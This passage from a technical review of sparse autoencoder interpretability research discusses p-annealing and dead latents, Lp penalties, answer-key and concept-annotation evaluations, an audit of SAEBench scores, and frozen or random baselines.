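Brzozowski and Chung tested p-annealing separately on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 4,096 latents and three random seeds. They trained these SAEs on 50 million tokens, a tenth of the SAEBench amount. Only about 73% of the latents were ever active, which left roughly 1,100 dead. They report about 20% dead latents for standard ReLU SAEs of this width, so p-annealing may produce somewhat more of them.

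A latent that is off on every input cannot easily recover, because neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty gives it any gradient. A small change to its encoder weights leaves its activation at zero, and a change to its decoder column has no effect because the column is multiplied by zero. Only a change to other parameters, such as the decoder's offset, can switch it back on.

A low p makes this more likely, because it can switch off a latent whose direction is still poor. At p = 0.2, the penalty pushes an activation of 0.01 towards zero 40 times as strongly as it pushes an activation of 1. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, also describes the penalty's unbounded slope near zero as a problem for gradient-based training.

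Brzozowski and Chung instead attribute dead latents to a mismatch between encoder and decoder. An ordinary SAE learns the two sets of weights separately, so a latent can detect one direction and write another. Such a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, so switching it off reduces the penalty while adding little error. Their remedy, aligned training, computes each latent's encoder row by adding a multiple of its decoder column to a freely learned vector, with the multiple chosen so that the dot product of row and column is 1. If the column is (1, 0) and the free vector is (0.2, 0.5), adding 0.8 times the column gives an encoder row of (1, 0.5), whose dot product with the column is 1.

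The constraint is looser than making the two sets of weights identical, which also reduced dead latents but harmed reconstruction. Combined with p-annealing, aligned training brought the share of dead latents close to zero at every sparsity level and raised explained variance at most levels. p-annealing alone scored slightly higher on loss recovered, but only in the sparsest SAEs.

Aligned training may prevent deaths that a low p would otherwise cause, or it may remove a problem that also existed under L1. These results are compatible with both explanations. Recording when each latent dies would help distinguish them, because deaths before p starts to fall cannot be due to a low p. The experiment also did not test whether the extra live latents match anything the model represents.

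### Lp penalties since 2025

Later papers mostly use p-annealing as a baseline, as in *AdaptiveK* (2025) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, and few have tried to improve it. Researchers have remained interested in the idea behind it, a penalty that affects strong activations less than weak ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) compares L1 with a logarithmic penalty on images of handwritten digits. When p is close to zero, f^p is approximately 1 + p × log f, so a logarithmic penalty behaves much like f^p with a very low p. With L1, the latent values ranged continuously from very small to large. The logarithmic penalty separated them into active and inactive groups, as a penalty closer to L0 should. This separation does not show that the right latents are active.

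Another approach applies the L1 penalty with a different strength for each quantity and updates the strengths during training. *Global Minimizers of ℓp-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to remove unneeded weights from a network. At each step, it replaces |x|^p with

p · |y|^(p−1) · |x| + a constant

where y is the value of x from the previous step. With p = 0.5, a value that was 0.25 gets an L1 strength of 1, and one that was 4 gets a strength of 0.25. The large value shrinks less, as it would under the Lp penalty, but each step involves only a weighted L1 penalty.

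*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar method to SAEs. Training starts with the same L1 strength for every latent, then gradually lowers it for latents that are regularly active. A latent whose strength will end at 0.2 of its original value is at 0.6 halfway through the transition. A second penalty, on squared activations, is meant to keep training stable. Like p-annealing, the method starts with L1 and later reduces shrinkage. But it relaxes the penalty for a regularly active latent on every input, even when the latent responds weakly, whereas p-annealing penalizes all weak activations more strongly.

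That difference matters less outside SAEs. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies an Lp penalty to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. The penalty is meant to set small values permanently to zero, whereas an SAE latent should be zero on most inputs but still respond when its feature appears.

### An answer key for one sentence pattern

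The labels in SAEBench describe texts, and a model might not use them in its computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided this problem by using the reference dictionary described earlier, which they had tested by its effects on GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they first appear. The dictionary reconstructs an activation by adding one direction for each attribute to the average activation.

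ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty preserved less of the model's performance than the reference dictionary did when their reconstructions replaced the real activations. SAEs trained on general web text preserved less than those trained on sentences from the task.

A harder test was to edit one attribute, for example to make the model behave as if the other name had come first. The researchers ran the SAE on the original sentence and on one with the desired attribute. A search then removed a few of the original sentence's latents and added a few from the other sentence, choosing those that brought the activation closest to its target. This method does not require knowing what the latents mean. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the other sentence's real activations.

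Swapping a single direction for another succeeded more than 80% of the time with the reference dictionary. The task-trained SAEs could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but they needed more changes. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect.

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs but about as well as the web-text ones, so for editing this task, directions learned from general text were no more useful than random directions with an encoder fitted to the task. But the web-text SAEs may have been weak examples. Most had 2 to 12 active latents and recovered 40% to 90% of the loss, and the researchers had not tuned them thoroughly.

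Many latents in both sets had recognisable meanings. The researchers scored each latent's best description with F1, as in the chess work, but also allowed descriptions that combined several names. F1 was a useful guide to which task-trained latents mattered. Keeping only those that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it.

The answer key also exposed two faults that an unlabelled comparison would have missed:

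- **Occlusion:** one part of the model used both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either had a similar effect on its predictions. The SAEs found latents for many names in the unrepeated role but few for names in the repeated role, whose directions were slightly smaller.
- **Over-splitting:** an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, was often spread over many latents with no clear meaning.

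Makelov and colleagues reproduced both faults in simple artificial models. They did not test p-annealing, which might worsen occlusion. In the one-latent calculation for the Lp penalty, lowering p from 1 to 0.2 raised the strength below which a feature is best left out from 0.20 to 0.60.

Like board state properties, these attributes have exact labels, and edits confirm that the model uses the attributes. The labels are exact because the researchers wrote the sentence patterns. But three attributes of one kind of sentence test a tiny part of GPT-2 small, while piece placement covers most of what a chess model needs to follow a game. Building such an answer key also requires already understanding the task, so it is hard to repeat across a whole language model.

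### Scoring against human annotations

Images offer many more labels, because people have already annotated large collections for other purposes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labels for 312 bird attributes, such as breast colour, and 80 categories of everyday object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

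Their simplest score is coverage with the activation threshold fixed at zero. A second version combines up to three latents and counts the attribute as present if any of them is active. The search picks one latent at a time, favouring precision over recall, and each new latent must help with cases the earlier ones missed.

In the earlier example with 100 knights on f3, this search would choose latent C first, even though latent A has a higher F1. It would then add B. Unlike board reconstruction, it would also add A if A detects the 30 knights that B and C miss.

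Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width, and this untrained score rose as the dictionary grew. The chess coverage scores have no such correction for width.

To check that a matched latent responds to the attribute itself, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, for example, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. If the latents for the added attribute become active in 40% more images, and those for the removed attribute in 30% fewer, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. The only edit to the everyday scenes was to remove an object.

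Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents in every design, much as board reconstruction exceeded coverage in chess. On the bird attributes, every SAE scored well below linear probes trained with the labels. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird images, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size, although the best size varied with the design, the images and the vision model.

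The edited pairs are a stronger test than any of the chess scores, which cannot distinguish a latent that detects a knight on f3 from one that detects the opening that usually puts it there. Similarly, one latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball. But the edits only show how the latents respond to changes in the input. They do not show that the vision model uses those latents, whereas edits to activations can show this for GPT-2 small.

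The annotations are also much less reliable than labels computed by replaying a chess game. Three of the images that most strongly activated the latents for orange upperparts showed birds with orange feathers on the underside. These were real errors, as the latents had apparently learned the colour but not its place. For a striped breast, however, some of the highest-ranked images did show stripes, and the annotation was wrong. In chess, a latent that is active when the property is labelled absent is always a false positive, but here someone has to check the picture.

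## Whether the scores used on language models track known features

The SAEBench scores are proxies for a comparison with a language model's true features. Chanin audited six of these scores in 2026: sparse probing, a newer version of it called sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Other researchers have used random baselines to test how well an SAE can score when part of it, or the network it is applied to, has learned nothing.

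### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b. Only the random choices during scoring, such as which latents to describe, changed between runs, so any difference between the results is noise.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
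| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

Relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, a gap smaller than the value in that column could easily be noise. Scores from sae-probes vary less than those from the original probing test, partly because sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five.

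In absolute terms, TPP is only about twice as noisy as single-latent probing, but the average TPP score is so low that another SAE would have to score nearly twice as high to be reliably better.

Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions: four basic measures of reconstruction and live latents, two sae-probes scores and the overall RAVEL score. On nine others, including single-latent probing and both SCR and TPP at 10 latents, a different version scored best with each seed. If the best version were random, this would happen on about 13 of the 34 scores, so a ranking from one seed may be due to chance here. However, nobody knows whether the four versions differ in quality, and if they don't, failing to separate them is not a flaw in a score.

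### Damaged SAEs

Chanin also made two damaged copies of a smaller Gemma SAE. The first kept the encoder but had shuffled decoder columns, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. The second had random weights and a threshold chosen to keep the same L0.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
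| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the SAE's reconstructions, but the probing and interpretability scores hardly change because they depend only on when latents are active. Coverage and board reconstruction also depend only on this, so they would not reflect the damage either. MCC would stay the same because shuffling changes which latent has which direction but not the set of directions. The F1 score for synthetic data would fall, since it depends on both the directions and when latents are active.

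The random SAE did worse on every test, so all six scores are at least somewhat informative. But it still scored 0.74 on the two probing tests, where guessing would give about 0.5. A researcher who saw only that score might think the SAE was weak but useful.

### Scores during training

Training is supposed to improve an SAE, so a score that falls as training continues is suspect. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma-2-2b, with L0 set to 50 or 100, and scored them at 28 points during training. The probing, interpretability and overall RAVEL scores rose.

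TPP rose when the test removed 10 latents but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR at 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger decline totals about 0.09 over the period measured, three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR.

Chanin takes the declines as a sign that the tests are faulty, but the declines could also be partly real. Training can make an SAE's directions worse when its L0 is too low, and these SAEs have an L0 below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method suggested for Gemma-2-2b. The rising probing scores don't rule this out, since probing can miss faults in the decoder. To find out whether SCR and TPP are wrong, one has to compare them with known features.

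### Comparing the scores with the truth

Chanin made this comparison with 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven L0 levels. The designs were the same as in the original benchmark study, so p-annealing and Gated SAEs were again left out. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP can run on synthetic data, using whether a known feature fires as the label, but automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text.

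Chanin calculated each score's rank correlation with MCC. A correlation of +1 means the score and MCC rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

The negative controls are tasks on the 12,288 least frequent features. Each SAE has only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. An SAE with better latents for the frequent features should have no particular advantage on the control tasks, so the correlation should be near zero.

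| Score | Latents used | Correlation with MCC, frequent features | Correlation with MCC, control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

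A combined task might be to detect whether either of two features is firing, just as "the letter L" could mean a capital or a lowercase one. SCR has no control because it needs samples in which two features fire together, and the rarer features almost never fire together.

Sparse probing tracks the known features well here. At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP is unrelated to MCC on the features the SAEs should have learned, but it tracks MCC on features they should not have learned. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing of the two groups. SCR tracks the known features at 10 latents, but at 500 it ranks the SAEs in mostly reverse order.

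The controls are not perfect, because a rare feature may often fire together with a frequent one, so a good latent for the frequent feature can help detect the rare one. When Chanin repeated the test on data whose features fired 1.5 times as often, the control correlation for single-feature probing rose to +0.73.

Chanin also faults SCR because its correlation at 10 latents varied from +0.90 to −0.10 between versions of the synthetic data. This is weak evidence against SCR, since each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. With five SAEs, even random rankings typically have correlations 0.5 away from zero.

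Chanin used a lenient standard, counting a score as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1. Single-feature probing with 16 latents correlates with F1 at −0.22. A latent that is often weakly active when its feature is absent has low precision and therefore a low F1, but a probe can ignore the weak activations by setting its own cutoff. This probing score is therefore of little use to researchers who want each latent to be active at the right times, as coverage requires.

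These results weaken part of the case for p-annealing on text. Its lead over plain ReLU SAEs on SCR and TPP is now only weak evidence in its favor, while its lead on RAVEL is stronger evidence. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score.

### How a perfect dictionary can lose

Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary. Its decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and its encoder returns the true strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. Still, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this dictionary on SCR with 10 latents.

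Chanin does not explain why, but a small calculation shows how it could happen. Let T be the property a classifier should detect and S a misleading one, with perpendicular directions and strength 1 each. Every sample in the biased training set has both properties or neither, so a natural solution is to add the readings for T and S and answer "yes" if the sum is above 1. The table shows how this classifier does on a balanced set before and after SCR removes latents for S.

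| Sample | Nothing removed | S fully removed | S half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| T only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

A sum of exactly 1 lies on the cutoff, so interference from other features determines the classifier's output, which is right half the time. A perfect dictionary removes S completely, which leaves every sample with T on the cutoff because SCR doesn't retrain the classifier. A worse SAE, whose latent captures only half of S, leaves enough of S to keep the samples with both properties above the cutoff. If an unbiased classifier reaches 100%, the perfect dictionary gets an SCR score of 0 and the worse SAE gets 0.5.

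Removing a fixed number of latents could also lower a good dictionary's score. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for S, so if the test removes ten, the other nine represent features that tend to occur with S. With 500 removals, the test deletes hundreds of accurate latents that have little to do with S, and may delete the one for T as well. This might explain why better SAEs score lower at that setting.

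### When every SAE passes

Sparse probing can give nearly the same score to SAEs with different MCCs. When the probe could use 16 latents to detect one frequent feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The probing task is too easy to distinguish latents that match a feature closely from those that match it roughly. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with a feature, but its activation is about 1 when the feature fires and below 0.3 when it doesn't. A probe with a cutoff of 0.5 is then always right, so raising the cosine similarity to 0.8 or 0.9 cannot improve the score. With 16 latents, the probe can also combine several poor detectors into a good one.

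The SAEs' scores can then differ only within the top 0.01 of the scale. On the Gemma SAE, the smallest reliable difference for five-latent sparse probing was 0.012, which is larger than that range. The order of the synthetic SAEs was still not random, since the scores had a correlation of +0.49 with MCC. On tasks that combine features, which are harder, the correlation with MCC was +0.87 when probes used 16 latents. Harder tasks may therefore improve the test more than additional easy ones.

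### Frozen components

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE can score when part of it is kept at or near its random starting values. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines trained on the same data. The Frozen Decoder keeps its random decoder directions throughout training. The Soft-Frozen Decoder learns its directions, but each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The Frozen Encoder keeps its random encoder directions and learns only its thresholds and decoder.

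They report that the baselines match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for single-latent probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test) and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. These figures take the best baseline for each score. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
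|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues drew the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they reflect some of the structure of the data. When the directions were drawn uniformly at random instead, the Frozen Decoder's explained variance fell to 0.43 and its single-latent probing score to 0.67.

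Saying that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is also a strong claim given these gaps. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs across layers and models, with three seeds each. The trained SAE scored significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so this test could hardly have distinguished them.

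### What matching scores can prove

Two SAEs with the same score may still have learned different amounts, as the narrow and wide SAEs in the chess and Othello experiments probably did.

The baselines also learn a good deal. The Frozen Decoder learns when each latent should be active, which is all that probing measures. Chanin's shuffled decoder had no effect on probing scores, so a random decoder would probably not lower them much as long as the encoder could still learn useful patterns. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of probing, and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.64 in that test.

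Directions in the Soft-Frozen Decoder can still turn by up to 37°, because they only need to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions. A direction that starts at u can become 0.8u + 0.6f, where f is the direction of a true feature perpendicular to u. Its similarity with f is then 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. That rules out close copies of the feature, but not latents that point substantially towards it.

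Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18° and a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This is stronger evidence against the test, because it shows that an SAE can do well on causal editing with directions far from any feature.

Even so, these scores support SAEs only to the extent that they exceed the baselines' scores. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is not evidence that an SAE has learned its directions well if one with random directions reaches 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well partly because the dictionary is large, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

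In an earlier abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they claim only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which is closer to what their experiments support. Chanin, who describes their work as complementary to his audit, adds that SAEs with entirely random weights fail all six tests, so some part of each baseline has to be trained for the scores to stay high.

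*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses a random baseline to test whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same directions. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged even though the similarity between two SAEs' decoders was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

Frozen baselines would be more informative where the features are known. On synthetic data, a frozen random decoder should have a low MCC even if it scores well on probing. On the chess model, comparing an SAE with the same baselines would show how much of its coverage depends on learned directions and how much comes from choosing the best of several thousand latents.

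### SAEs on untrained language models

Another way to test a score is to randomise the network rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on three random versions of it: the model before training, the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size, and the model with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

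In the interpretability test, a language model reads a latent's description and several texts with marked tokens, then judges which texts have the right tokens marked. Latents from the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest model. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance. Explained variance also did not clearly separate trained from random models.

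Heap and colleagues measured whether each latent's activation was concentrated on one token or spread over many. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but still responded to only one or a few in the random models. A random network still passes on information about the current word, and a latent that is active only on "nature" is very easy to describe.

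One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives the same explanation for the similar scores. The discussion also quotes an earlier control from the 2023 SAE work led by Trenton Bricken. In a one-layer model with random weights, his group found many latents for single tokens but could not make much sense of the others. The high scores of random models may therefore reflect the interpretability test more than the SAEs.

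The chess scores separated trained from random networks much better, with board reconstruction at 0.01 on the random model and at least 0.67 on the trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data, because individual concepts are rare in language, while useful concepts in a board game need not be. This explanation is not very convincing for piece placement. At most 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once, so a typical one is true less than 5% of the time.

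The choice of tokens is a more likely reason. Karvonen and colleagues scored chess latents only at the period token before White's move. A latent that responds only to the current token is useless there, because locating a piece requires information from earlier in the game.

The Othello result fits this explanation. In Othello the current token does vary, and it names the square where the opponent has just placed a disc. An SAE that located only that disc on each board, without errors, would average a reconstruction score of just over 0.08, and the random Othello model scored 0.08.

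Researchers could apply the same control to text by scoring latents only at one common word, such as "the", and testing whether they track facts that appear earlier in the passage. A latent for the word itself would be active every time, so it could not distinguish one passage from another.
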